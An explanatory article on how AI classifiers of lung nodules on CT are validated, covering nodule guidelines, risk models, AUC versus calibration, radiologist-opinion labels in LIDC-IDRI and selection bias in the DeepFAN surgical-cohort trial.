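# Validating AI classifiers of lung nodules on CT: what is needed beyond discrimination

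## What a nodule classifier is for, and what the AUC does not measure

A lung nodule is a roughly round patch of dense tissue in the lung, at most 3 centimetres across, that shows up on a chest X-ray or a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays). Most nodules are harmless, but a few are early lung cancers, and a radiologist often cannot tell from one scan whether a nodule is cancerous. A nodule classifier is software that analyses a nodule on a CT scan and returns either a score for how likely it is to be malignant or a label, benign or malignant.

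Researchers mostly judge this software by its discrimination, meaning how well its scores rank malignant nodules above benign ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. But a doctor has to decide what to do next for one patient, and whether a score helps with that decision depends on several things besides the ranking.

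### How nodules come to light

Some nodules are found in screening, which gives a low-dose CT scan every year or two to people who have no symptoms but are at high risk of lung cancer, mostly long-term smokers. Much of the evidence for screening comes from the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). Its investigators assigned 53,454 current and former smokers aged 55 to 74 to three yearly rounds of either low-dose CT or chest X-ray. Deaths from lung cancer were 20% lower in the CT group, according to *Pulmonary nodules*, a review by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026). Developers also widely use the trial's scans to train and test classifiers.

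Other nodules are found by accident, for example when a patient has a chest CT after a fall or before a heart operation. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), these nodules are the most common incidental finding in radiology that needs action, and they have become more common as scanners have become sharper. In two large Dutch hospitals, the share of patients with a new nodule rose from 9% in 2010 to 17% in 2017.

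Biopsied nodules, which looked suspicious enough for a doctor to take a tissue sample, are a much smaller group. They were first found through screening, by chance, or because the patient had symptoms. Cancer is far more common among them because doctors have already excluded most harmless nodules before the biopsy.

Most nodules are benign because many conditions other than cancer can produce the same appearance on an image. Ye and colleagues list patches of inflammation that clear up by themselves, granulomas (the remains of an infection), hamartomas (harmless lumps of disordered tissue) and small lymph nodes inside the lung, alongside early cancers and tumours that have spread from elsewhere. In the NLST, 24.2% of the CT screening examinations were positive, and more than 96% of these were false positives. Health check-ups in Japan found nodules in 26.3% of 7,956 people and lung cancer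 in 0.44%. At a Korean centre, the figures for 6,406 people were 35.0% and 0.36%. Gounder (2026), in *Doctors find only 1 in 4 lung cancers as early …*, reports that about 1.6 million people in the United States have a newly found nodule each year, and more than 95% of them do not have cancer.

### The decision and its two errors

A doctor who learns of a nodule can do nothing, or order another CT some months later to see whether it has grown. The next step up is PET-CT, a scan taken after injecting radioactive sugar, which collects in tissue that uses a lot of energy. Cancers often show up on it, but so does inflammation, and a slow-growing cancer may not. A biopsy gives a tissue diagnosis if the needle reaches the right spot. Surgery provides both a diagnosis and treatment.

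If doctors do too little, a patient can lose the best chance of a cure. In two trials cited by Gounder, surgeons removed either a whole lobe of the lung or part of one from patients with lung cancers of 2 centimetres or less, and between 79% and 94% of the patients were alive five years later. A cancer that grows unmonitored for two years may have spread too far for surgery to remove it.

Unnecessary testing and treatment also harm patients, and because most nodules are benign, many more people are at risk of this harm. A needle biopsy can collapse a lung or cause bleeding, and an operation for a benign nodule removes lung tissue unnecessarily. In PLuSS, an American cohort of 3,642 current and former smokers, screening detected more early cancers, but Ye and colleagues report that it also led to extensive follow-up imaging and to procedures for benign disease.

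A repeat scan can mislead if it comes too soon. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol of the Australian National Lung Cancer Screening Program* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of 76 screening-detected cancers, of which only 7% had grown measurably after three months. A lack of growth at three months is therefore weak evidence that a nodule is benign.

How closely to follow small nodules is still unsettled. *Less intensive follow-up of small pulmonary nodules does not significantly increase risk …* (Ryu, 2026) reports on a trial that randomised clusters of patients to more or less intensive follow-up. The trial did not show that the less intensive schedule was noninferior, which means the schedule could still be worse by more than the margin the investigators had agreed to tolerate. This is a weaker result than the article's title suggests.

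### Guidelines that go by size and type

Guidelines are meant to help radiologists make the same recommendation for the same nodule. The simplest ones use diameter and type. On CT, a solid nodule hides the blood vessels and airways behind it, a ground-glass nodule is a faint haze that leaves them visible, and a part-solid nodule has both solid and ground-glass areas. Type matters because a ground-glass nodule is seldom dangerous in the short run. In I-ELCAP, a large international screening cohort, 2,392 people had a pure ground-glass nodule and 73 (3.1%) turned out to have lung cancer. In a part-solid nodule, the size and growth of the solid part point to an invasive tumour.

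The ACR created Lung-RADS, its scheme for screening scans, in 2014 and revised it in 2019 and 2022 (*ACR Lung-RADS v2022*, 2024). The sizes below are for a person's first scan and come from the 2022 version (v2022), which the Australian and Norwegian programmes discussed here rely on. ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022) sets out that version in full.

| Category | Solid | Part-solid | Ground-glass | Next step |
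|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, benign | under 6 mm | under 6 mm | under 30 mm | CT in 12 months |
| 3, probably benign | 6 to under 8 mm | 6 mm or more, solid part under 6 mm | 30 mm or more | CT in 6 months |
| 4A, suspicious | 8 to under 15 mm | 6 mm or more, solid part 6 to under 8 mm | – | CT in 3 months, perhaps PET-CT |
| 4B, very suspicious | 15 mm or more | solid part 8 mm or more | – | referral, and further CT, PET-CT or biopsy as needed |

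Category 1 is for people with no nodule or an unmistakably benign one, and category 4X is for nodules with extra warning signs, such as spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge). The size limits are lower for nodules that were not on the previous scan, so a new solid nodule goes into category 4B at 8 millimetres instead of 15. Categories 3 and 4 count as a positive screen.

Each Lung-RADS category has an approximate risk of cancer. Heußel's *Lung-RADS*, a summary sheet from a chest hospital in Heidelberg, lists the risks for the 2019 version as under 1% in category 2, 1 to 2% in category 3, 5 to 15% in 4A and over 15% in 4B. *Baseline results from the Norwegian radiology-led lung cancer screening pilot* reports 1,005 participants, of whom 34 were in category 3, 80 in 4A and 23 in 4B. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 1, 9 and 12 of them respectively, or about 3%, 11% and 52%. The numbers are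 small, but the risk rose with each category and roughly matched the expected values. The distribution of participants matched less well, since the ACR expects about 9% of those screened to be in category 3 and 4% in 4A, and the Norwegian figures were 3% and 8%. Yee reports on the radiology news site AuntMinnie that Dexter Mendoza of Mount Sinai and his colleagues concluded from an American study that Lung-RADS may perform differently in everyday practice than in research.

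For incidental nodules in adults, many radiologists use the 2017 guideline of the Fleischner Society, an international society for chest radiology. It is also based mainly on nodule size and type. A single solid nodule under 6 millimetres needs no routine follow-up in a low-risk patient, and a CT at 12 months is optional in a high-risk one. At 6 to 8 millimetres, the patient has another CT after 6 to 12 months. Above 8 millimetres, the doctor considers a CT at three months, a PET-CT or a biopsy. The society set the 6-millimetre threshold so that follow-up would begin at a cancer risk of roughly 1%.

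### Guidelines that go by estimated risk

Diameter and type leave out much that a doctor knows about the patient, and risk models put some of it back. The oldest in common use is the Mayo model, which researchers at the Mayo Clinic derived in 1997 from 629 patients with a single nodule of 4 to 30 millimetres. It is a logistic regression. The doctor computes

x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoker + 1.3388 × past cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

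and the probability of malignancy is 1 / (1 + e^−x). Age is in years. The yes-or-no items count as 1 or 0, "smoker" includes former smokers, and "past cancer" means a cancer outside the chest more than five years ago. For a 65-year-old smoker with a smooth 12-millimetre nodule in an upper lobe and no earlier cancer, the result is 23%. If the same nodule is spiculated, it is 46%.

The Brock model, also called PanCan after the Canadian screening study that supplied its data, estimates the probability of cancer in nodules found in screening. Its inputs are age, sex, family history of lung cancer, emphysema, the number of nodules, and the nodule's size, type, location and spiculation. The Herder model starts from a Mayo-type probability and adjusts it by how bright the nodule appears on PET. Its data came from only 106 patients at a referral clinic where cancer was common.

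Guidelines, not these models, set the risk thresholds at which management changes. Under the 2013 American College of Chest Physicians guideline, a patient with a solid nodule over 8 millimetres and a risk below 5% has repeat CT scans. The usual next step is PET for a risk between 5% and 65%, and surgery for a risk above 65%. Both versions of the 65-year-old's nodule fall within the middle band.

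The British Thoracic Society's 2015 guideline uses two of the models in sequence, Brock and then Herder. Doctors discharge patients with nodules under 5 millimetres across, or under 80 cubic millimetres in volume, and keep those with slightly larger ones under CT surveillance. They calculate the Brock risk for nodules of at least 8 millimetres or 300 cubic millimetres. Patients with a Brock risk below 10% stay under CT surveillance, and those at 10% or more have a PET-CT, after which the doctor calculates the Herder risk. If the Herder risk is below 10%, the patient returns to surveillance. The doctor considers a biopsy if it is from 10 to 70%, and removal of the nodule or another treatment if it is above 70%.

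Australia's national screening programme goes furthest in using a risk estimate to guide care. McCusker and colleagues explain its risk bands. The main evidence for these bands comes from the International Lung Screening Trial (ILST), the only prospective study of nodule management by Brock risk.

| Brock risk on the first scan | Next step in Australia | Cancers within two years in the ILST |
|---|---|---|
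| under 1.5% | CT in 24 months | 8 of 3,381 people (0.2%) |
| 1.5% to under 6% | CT in 12 months | 10 of 621 (1.6%) |
| 6% to under 10% | CT in 6 months | 8% for the whole range from 6% to under 30% |
| 10% to under 30% | CT in 3 months | as above |
| 30% or more | referral to a lung specialist | 58 of 125 (46%) |

The last group in the trial also included people whom a radiologist had referred on suspicion, so its 46% does not reflect the model alone. The split is at 10% because nodules with a Brock risk of 10% to 30% are very unlikely to measure less than 8 millimetres, so most small nodules avoid a three-month scan that could hardly detect their growth.

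Each model has limits that come from how it was developed. Brock does not account for growth, so the Australian programme uses it only on a first scan. It also does not cover nodules in the airways or cancers that begin in the wall of a cyst. Ye and colleagues add that it does not transfer directly to incidental nodules or to referral clinics with many cancers, and that the accuracy of the Mayo model's risks varies between populations. A classifier that returns a percentage is meant to be used at the same point in these pathways as Brock or Mayo, and the same doubts apply to it. The 10% in the British guideline means an actual risk of one in ten, so the guideline does not fit a program whose "10%" means something else.

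### What the accuracy figures mean

Once a doctor has fixed a threshold, four proportions describe how a classifier performs at it. Sensitivity is the share of malignant nodules that score at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of benign nodules that score below it. Both group nodules by diagnosis, but a doctor has the score and needs to infer the diagnosis, so predictive values group nodules by score instead. The positive predictive value is the share of nodules at or above the threshold that are malignant, and the negative predictive value is the share of those below it that are benign. In the Norwegian pilot, 137 people had a positive screen by the ACR's definition and 22 of them had cancer, a positive predictive value of 16%. Predictive values change with prevalence, the share of nodules in a cohort that are malignant, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

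Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. More intuitively, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half.

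The AUC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed cancer rates. If a classifier is well calibrated, about one in ten nodules with a predicted risk of about 10% turns out to be malignant.

### Five nodules and a 10% threshold

A small example with fictitious scores shows how much ranking performance and calibration can differ. Nodules A and B are malignant, and C, D and E are benign.

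| Nodule | Truth | Score | Score after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 90% | 45% |
| B | malignant | 18% | 9% |
| C | benign | 70% | 35% |
| D | benign | 16% | 8% |
| E | benign | 6% | 3% |

Two malignant nodules (A and B) and three benign ones (C, D and E) make six pairs of one malignant and one benign nodule. A scores higher than C, D and E, which gives three correct pairs. B scores higher than D and E but lower than C, which gives two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

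Halving keeps the nodules in the same order, so the same five pairs are correct and the AUC is still 0.83. Any other change that preserves the order would also leave the AUC unchanged.

Halving the scores does, however, change how patients are classified at a 10% threshold. With the original scores, A, B, C and D are all at or above 10%, so sensitivity is 2 out of 2, specificity is 1 out of 3, and the positive predictive value is 2 out of 4. With the halved scores, B and D fall below 10%. Sensitivity falls to 1 out of 2, specificity rises to 2 out of 3, and the positive predictive value happens to stay at one half. If a British doctor used the halved scores instead of the Brock risk, the patient with nodule D would be spared an unnecessary PET-CT, but the patient with nodule B, who has cancer, would get surveillance instead of a PET-CT.

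The two sets of scores differ in calibration. The original five risks add up to 200%, or two expected cancers, which matches the two actual cancers. The halved risks add up to only one expected cancer. Five nodules are far too few for a real check, which needs many more patients and the methods described in a later section. A hospital that knew its software returned half the true risk could act at 5% and make the same decisions as with the original scores, but the AUC would not reveal that the risks needed correcting.

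The same five nodules also show how much an AUC depends on which cases a study includes. A study of nodules already selected for biopsy might leave out E, the easiest benign case. Three of the four remaining pairs would then be ranked correctly, and the AUC would drop to 0.75 although no score had changed. Readers therefore need to know who was in the cohort and how they were selected, as well as the size and type of the nodules. If A and B had been 20 millimetres across and the benign nodules 5, diameter alone would have given an AUC of 1, and a classifier's high AUC might reflect little more than nodule size.

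In a real study, the truth column comes from a reference standard, which may be pathology, follow-up scans or, in some datasets, radiologists' opinion. Suppose nobody biopsied C and it was in fact a cancer. With C relabelled as malignant, all six pairs are in the right order and the AUC rises from 0.83 to 1.

Even with a suitable cohort, sound labels and well-calibrated risks, someone still has to decide whether acting at 10% is worth it. In the example, using the original scores finds the cancer in B but also sends the patients with C and D for PET-CT scans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless scan, and the AUC takes neither harm into account. Net benefit is one way to quantify the trade-off. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives, after multiplying the false positives by a weight that depends on the threshold.

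## The LIDC-IDRI dataset: labels that record radiologists' opinions

Many published studies of nodule classifiers use radiologists' opinions as the reference standard because they rely on a public dataset, LIDC-IDRI (the Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative). *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) identified 53 eligible deep-learning papers that classified nodules as benign or malignant. Of these, 40 used LIDC-IDRI and five used the NLST.

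### How radiologists rated the nodules

Seven academic centres and eight imaging companies assembled 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), which distributes them. Four experienced chest radiologists read each scan twice. In the first reading, each worked alone and marked nodules of 3 millimetres or more, smaller nodules, and other lesions. In the second, each saw the other three radiologists' anonymised marks and could revise their own, but they did not have to agree. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, but all four did so for only 928 of them, so many nodules have ratings from fewer than four radiologists.

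The radiologists outlined each of these larger nodules, rated features such as spiculation, and rated the likelihood of malignancy from 1 to 5. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* lists 1 as "Highly Unlikely for Cancer", 3 as "Indeterminate Likelihood" and 5 as "Highly Suspicious for Cancer". The radiologists had no clinical information, and Zhang and colleagues note that the ratings assumed every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. The ratings therefore could not reflect differences between patients in age, smoking or earlier cancer, all of which change the risk in the Mayo model.

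Few patients have a confirmed diagnosis. *Multi-View Soft Attention-Based Model for the Classification of Lung Cancer-Associated Disabilities* reports diagnostic data for 157 of the 1,010 patients, and "unknown" is a permitted entry. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) used the 113 patients (11%) with a definite diagnosis. The evidence was a biopsy, surgery, the later course of the disease, or two years of scans without change. Some diagnoses apply to the patient and not to a particular nodule, so they do not show which of several nodules was cancerous. TCIA says that the project has ended and that it cannot obtain more diagnoses.

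### From ratings to labels

Most classifiers learn from a single label per nodule, benign or malignant. To create this label, researchers first work out which radiologists' marks belong to the same nodule. They then combine the ratings, usually by averaging them, and choose two cut-offs. They label nodules above the higher cut-off malignant and those below the lower one benign, and drop the rest.

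Papers differ in their cut-offs and in how they handle multiple ratings of the same nodule. *Interpretative Computer-aided Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2021) dropped nodules with a mean rating of exactly 3, while *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (2026) dropped those with means between 2.5 and 3.5. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) dropped everything between 2 and 4. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* (Guo, Yu and Yin, 2026) used the median instead of the mean. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) treated each radiologist's rating as a separate record and dropped the 3s.

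The last two columns of the table apply these rules to two fictitious nodules.

| Study | Benign | Malignant | Kept | Rated 3, 4, 4, 4 | Rated 2, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretative Computer-aided Lung Cancer Diagnosis* | mean below 3 | mean above 3 | 1,004 nodules | malignant | benign |
| *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* | mean below 2.5 | mean above 3.5 | 809 nodules | malignant | dropped |
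| Guo and colleagues | median 2 or less | median 4 or more | 616 nodules | malignant | dropped |
| Ali and colleagues | mean 2 or less | mean 4 or more | 1,106 nodules | dropped | dropped |
| Narayanan | rating of 1 or 2 | rating of 4 or 5 | 3,918 ratings | 3 malignant records | 1 benign record |

The numbers also differ because some studies required ratings from three or four radiologists, while Ali and colleagues accepted a single one.

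Ali and colleagues dropped 1,558 of 2,664 nodules (58%), the ones that radiologists were unsure about or disagreed on. A doctor gains little from software that recognises a nodule every radiologist already considers harmless. A classifier could help most with the uncertain nodules, because they are the ones that lead to repeat scans, PET-CT and biopsies.

Dropping these nodules also makes the test easier, because the remaining benign and malignant nodules look less alike. Guo and colleagues tested one model on LIDC-IDRI under two labelling rules. Its AUC was 0.70 on the 616 nodules in the table and 0.65 on the 1,625 kept under a looser rule. Ali and colleagues ran their finished classifier on the nodules they had dropped, and 34% scored above its threshold for malignancy. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell how many of that 34% were malignant.

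### Two studies from 2026

Ali and colleagues built their classifier as a concept bottleneck network, which first estimates features that a radiologist would recognise, such as spiculation, and bases its malignancy score on them. Theirs is a hybrid, so the score also draws on the image directly. They trained it on 786 nodules, tuned it on 162 and held out 158 for the final test, with no patient in more than one group.

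The AUC on the held-out nodules was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). The researchers had already set the threshold at 0.23, using the tuning nodules. At that threshold, the classifier flagged 41 of 47 malignant nodules and 14 of 111 benign ones.

The classifier caught all 29 malignant nodules with a mean rating above 4, but missed six of the 18 with a mean of exactly 4, the cut-off. Four of those six had been rated by only one radiologist, so in these cases a "missed cancer" means that the software's classification differed from one person's rating. Ali and colleagues caution that this pattern does not mean the labels were wrong. Only a diagnosis could show whether the label or the software was wrong in each case.

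In a secondary analysis, the researchers replaced the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The AUC rose to 0.98 and missed nodules fell from six to one, but false alarms rose from 14 to 26. Because the labels are radiologists' opinions, these changes show only that the second version disagreed with the radiologists on different nodules. A reader would need confirmed diagnoses to weigh five more cancers found against 12 more false alarms.

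Narayanan used 3,918 ratings from 742 patients to test whether a network predicts malignancy better if it also learns to recognise spiculation and lobulation (a scalloped outline). On 628 held-out ratings from 112 patients, the AUC was 0.552 without the extra features and 0.558 with them, both close to chance. The network was small and trained for only five passes through the data, so the poor result is probably due more to the training than to the ratings.

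Treating each rating as a separate record can also give a nodule contradictory labels. If one radiologist rates a nodule 2 and another rates it 4, nearly the same image appears once as benign and once as malignant, and a classifier can hardly get both right. Narayanan describes the model as predicting radiologists' assessment of risk, not whether a patient has cancer.

Ali and colleagues also tested their classifier, unchanged, on 536 nodules from another public dataset, LNDb. Its AUC fell to 0.79, with a sensitivity of 64% (47 of 74 malignant nodules) and a specificity of 83%. Testing on data from elsewhere usually makes a validation more convincing, but the reference standard was again radiologists' opinion, with the same cut-offs. According to *Tri-Reader* (2026), five radiologists annotated LNDb, with one to three reading each scan. Of the 27 malignant nodules the classifier missed, 24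 had a rating of exactly 4 and 20 had been rated by only one radiologist.

The lower AUC may be due to differences in the scanners, the nodules or how radiologists used the scale. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations or estimate how many cancers the classifier would find at a new hospital.

### What agreement with radiologists can show

Suppose a test includes ten cancers, and radiologists rate eight of them 5 for malignancy and the other two 2. A classifier that copies the radiologists exactly has an AUC of 1 and a sensitivity of 100% against their labels, but it finds only eight of the ten cancers. A better classifier that flags all ten is scored as having two false positives.

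A high AUC measured against radiologists' opinions therefore means that the software agrees with radiologists, which could be useful in a hospital without a chest specialist. It cannot be evidence that the software detects cancers that radiologists misjudge, because those cancers are labeled benign.

Calibration has the same limitation. For a classifier trained on these labels, a well-calibrated "10%" means that radiologists would call one in ten such nodules malignant, and the proportion that are cancer may differ.

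Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, measured how much reference standards based on opinion can distort results, using chest X-rays from 50 patients with confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal scans. They combined the readings of ten radiologists into five such standards, which identified between 60% and 73% of the cancers. Judged by these standards instead of the confirmed diagnoses, a commercial detection program appeared 4 to 15 percentage points more sensitive and 10 to 18 points less specific. The standards counted overlooked cancers as normal, so missing them did not lower the program's measured sensitivity, and finding them counted as false positives. Cancers are harder to see on X-rays than on CT, and the program had to find nodules, not classify them, so the size of the bias may differ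 for nodule classifiers, but the same mechanism applies.

### Models trained on opinions and on diagnoses

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a test set of 180 solid nodules, half of them malignant, all diagnosed by biopsy. They trained one network on LIDC-IDRI ratings, excluding nodules rated 3, and another of the same design on the biopsy results. They always tested the second network on nodules left out of its training. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

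| Training labels | Malignant nodules flagged | Benign nodules flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' ratings | 88 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 61% |
| Biopsy results | 57 of 90 | 36 of 90 | 62% |

The two networks had almost the same accuracy, and neither was good enough to guide care. However, the network trained on radiologists' opinions classified most benign nodules as malignant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that radiologists lean towards rating nodules as malignant.

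Case mix could also explain much of the result. Even the benign nodules in the test had been biopsied, presumably because they looked suspicious, whereas the benign nodules in the LIDC-IDRI training set had looked harmless to radiologists. A higher threshold might also have removed some of the false alarms. The network trained on biopsy results had a different disadvantage, as it could learn from at most 144 nodules at a time.

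Zhang and colleagues then relabelled the LIDC-IDRI nodules according to which biopsied nodules they most resembled. More than half of the nodules rated 4 changed label, and most of those rated 3 were relabelled benign. A network trained on all the new labels was 67% accurate. The researchers say the new labels remain suspect until someone can check them against clinical information.

Guo and colleagues did the reverse, training on diagnoses and testing on radiologists' opinions. Their training data came from LUNA25, a collection of NLST scans in which pathology had confirmed the cancers and benign nodules had remained stable, with a median follow-up of at least six years. The model's AUC was 0.89 on held-out LUNA25 nodules and 0.70 against the LIDC-IDRI ratings.

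The models' thresholds did not transfer to LIDC-IDRI. At the threshold chosen on LUNA25, the model flagged only 52 of the 301 nodules that radiologists had considered malignant, while a related model in the same study flagged 93% of them, along with about 90% of the benign ones. The low count therefore doesn't show that radiologists see cancer too readily. The lower AUC cannot be attributed to the labels alone either, because the scans had also changed.

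Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, most of them at the company Median Technologies, argue in *Rethinking Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) that a model that outperforms radiologists must also outperform models trained on radiologists' opinions. Their model, trained on NLST diagnoses, had an AUC of 0.975 in 481 patients, compared with an average of 0.89 for radiologists. Their conclusion does not follow, because a model trained on many radiologists' ratings can average out their individual mistakes and do better than any one of them. A direct comparison would still be necessary.

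### The case for opinion labels

Confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect because they require a biopsy, an operation or years of follow-up. Doctors cannot justify a biopsy of a probably harmless nodule just to label a dataset. Radiologists can rate any nodule from a single scan, so ratings cover the ordinary nodules that a dataset limited to pathology leaves out, without the wait for follow-up.

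Radiologists' opinions also carry information about cancer. In the study by Bodard and colleagues, radiologists had an AUC of 0.89. A free, widely used dataset is convenient for comparing two network designs, even if some labels are wrong. *NodMAISI* (2025) uses LIDC-IDRI in this way but calls the labels "Radiologist Suspicion Labels" and describes them as a proxy not confirmed by pathology.

Radiologists' opinions are the right standard for some purposes. Spiculation is visible on the image, so radiologists' ratings are a reasonable way to teach software to recognise it. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses LIDC-IDRI for eight such features and takes its malignancy labels from two screening cohorts. Feature ratings still need checking, because TCIA warns that the centres used inconsistent scales for spiculation and lobulation in about 100 of the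 early cases.

Asking more radiologists can make labels more reproducible. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared ways of combining the opinions of six radiologists on each of 1,100 chest X-rays. But radiologists who agree can still be wrong about whether a nodule is cancerous.

Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), all at Google Health, discuss how to report such results in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They define a reference standard as the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. If there is no gold standard, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome can serve. They say researchers may also compare software with something that meets neither description, but should then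 report agreement and not claim accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. Under that rule, Ali and colleagues would report the 87% sensitivity in their internal test as 87% agreement with radiologists on nodules rated 4 or higher.

The LIDC-IDRI ratings are hard to justify as a proxy for diagnosis in a final test of malignancy prediction, because public data with confirmed outcomes now exist. LUNA25 alone contains 6,163 nodules, 555 of them malignant. Developers can still train on radiologists' opinions, then test against diagnoses.

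## DeepFAN: a trial made up only of nodules that had been removed

The most certain diagnosis of a lung nodule comes from removing it and examining it under a microscope. In *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier on nodules with pathology results and tested it in a clinical trial on nodules that surgeons had removed. Using pathology results avoids relying on radiologists' opinions as labels, but including only removed nodules restricts the trial to a small and unusual group of patients.

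*Nature Cancer* published the study in 2026. The figures below come from the preprint, and the main ones match those in the announcement by Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH, 2026), which led the work. China's medical device regulator has registered DeepFAN. Three members of the research team work for Deepwise, which makes the software.

### How the trial worked

DeepFAN analyses a cube of lung about 77 millimetres wide, centred on the nodule. One network, a vision transformer, extracts features of the nodule and its surroundings. Another extracts details such as density, spiculation and lobulation. A third network combines these features into a probability of malignancy. The software labels the nodule malignant if the probability reaches a fixed threshold.

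Nine hospitals in seven Chinese provinces supplied 11,438 nodules from 8,172 patients for development. The researchers trained DeepFAN on 7,873 of the nodules, tuned it on a validation set of 1,216 and held back 2,349 for an internal test, in which the AUC was 0.939.

For the trial, the investigators retrospectively collected the preoperative CT scans of 400 patients from three other hospitals, in Beijing, Wuhan and Huangshi. The patients had 463 nodules, of which 241 were malignant and 222 benign. Twelve radiologists with one to five years of experience read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart. Six read first without DeepFAN and then with it, and the other six did the reverse. This design allows each reader's aided result to be compared with their own unaided result, and any benefit from seeing the scans a second time applies equally to aided and unaided reading.

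A handbook showed the readers where each nodule was, so they only had to classify it. They had no clinical information. They labelled each nodule benign or malignant and rated it from 1 to 10. In the aided readings they also saw DeepFAN's label, but not its probability.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFAN alone | 0.954 | 95.0% | 85.1% |
| Readers without DeepFAN | 0.667 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
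| Readers with DeepFAN | 0.776 | 76.9% | 73.1% |

The readers' AUC rose by 0.109 on average (95% confidence interval 0.083 to 0.135), but the gain varied a lot between readers. One reader's accuracy went from 66% to 88%, while another's stayed at 73%. Even with the software's help, the readers as a group remained far less accurate than the software alone.

When shown DeepFAN's label, the readers corrected 43% of their false alarms and 41% of their missed cancers, but they also made new mistakes. Correcting 43% of the false alarms would by itself have lowered the false-alarm rate from 40% to about 23%, but it fell only to 27%. The readers must therefore have called about four in every 100 benign nodules malignant after first calling them benign, either because DeepFAN misled them or because they judged the same scan differently a month later.

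The trial is good evidence that inexperienced radiologists classify these nodules better with DeepFAN than without it. Zhu and colleagues say they do not know whether experienced radiologists would also benefit. As in other reader studies, the readings did not affect anyone's care, because all 400 patients had already had their operations.

### Which nodules reach a surgeon

Every benign nodule in the trial had looked worrying enough for a surgeon to remove it. These nodules averaged 11.6 millimetres across, and 37% were spiculated and 75% lobulated. Zhu and colleagues also ran DeepFAN on 17,892 nodules from NLST scans. Of these, 94% were benign, and the average diameter was only 6.6 millimetres.

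In *An artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system for the prediction of benignity and malignancy*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested a different classifier on 260 patients who had surgery at a hospital in Dalian, and 87 of the nodules were benign. Pathologists found inflammation in 38 of these, granulomatous inflammation in 15, hamartomas in 11 and overgrown fibrous tissue in 11. The rest were tuberculosis, deposits of carbon dust and lymph nodes.

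Many of the Dalian nodules also had time to resolve before surgery, since 60 of the patients took antibiotics and 146 were followed for one to six months. Infections that clear up in that time are not operated on, so the benign nodules in a surgical cohort are mostly ones that persisted. In ordinary practice, a classifier also has to assess nodules that will resolve.

Surgery also selects among the malignant nodules. A surgical cohort leaves out patients too frail for an operation and cancers that have spread too far for surgery. It also leaves out cancers that doctors mistook for harmless nodules and did not remove, where a second opinion from software might have mattered most.

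Studying only nodules that were removed can change a classifier's measured sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant, and a classifier flags 80 of the malignant nodules and 90 of the 900 benign ones. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%. Surgeons tend to base their suspicion on the same features the classifier uses, so suppose they remove half of the nodules it flags and one in ten of the others. They would remove 42 malignant nodules, 40 of them flagged, and 126 benign ones, 45 of them flagged. A study of the removed nodules would report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64%.

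Including only nodules that were removed can raise or lower the AUC. It falls if the benign nodules left in the study are those that most resemble cancer, which may be why all eight models tested in *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models for Screening-detected, Incidental, and Biopsied Pulmonary Nodules* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did poorly on biopsied nodules. It rises if the nodules left out are hard to classify, such as faint cancers that did not seem worth removing. DeepFAN was also trained on the same kind of patient as those in the trial, an advantage the eight models may not have had.

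At the same threshold, DeepFAN had higher sensitivity in the trial than on the NLST scans (95.0% vs. 88.9%) and lower specificity (85.1% vs. 89.7%). The fictitious clinic showed the same pattern, although the trial and NLST patients differ in many other ways.

### Removing surplus cancers

Zhu and colleagues describe the 400 patients as consecutive, which normally means that a study includes everyone who meets its criteria, in order of arrival. But the study also excluded "redundant malignant cases" to bring the ratio of malignant to benign cases close to one. The methods section gives no rule for deciding which cases were redundant.

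The trial may have excluded many malignant nodules. In the development hospitals 78% of the nodules were malignant, and in Dalian 67%. If the trial hospitals had a similar mix, their 222 benign nodules would have come with between 440 and 770 malignant ones, but the trial included 241.

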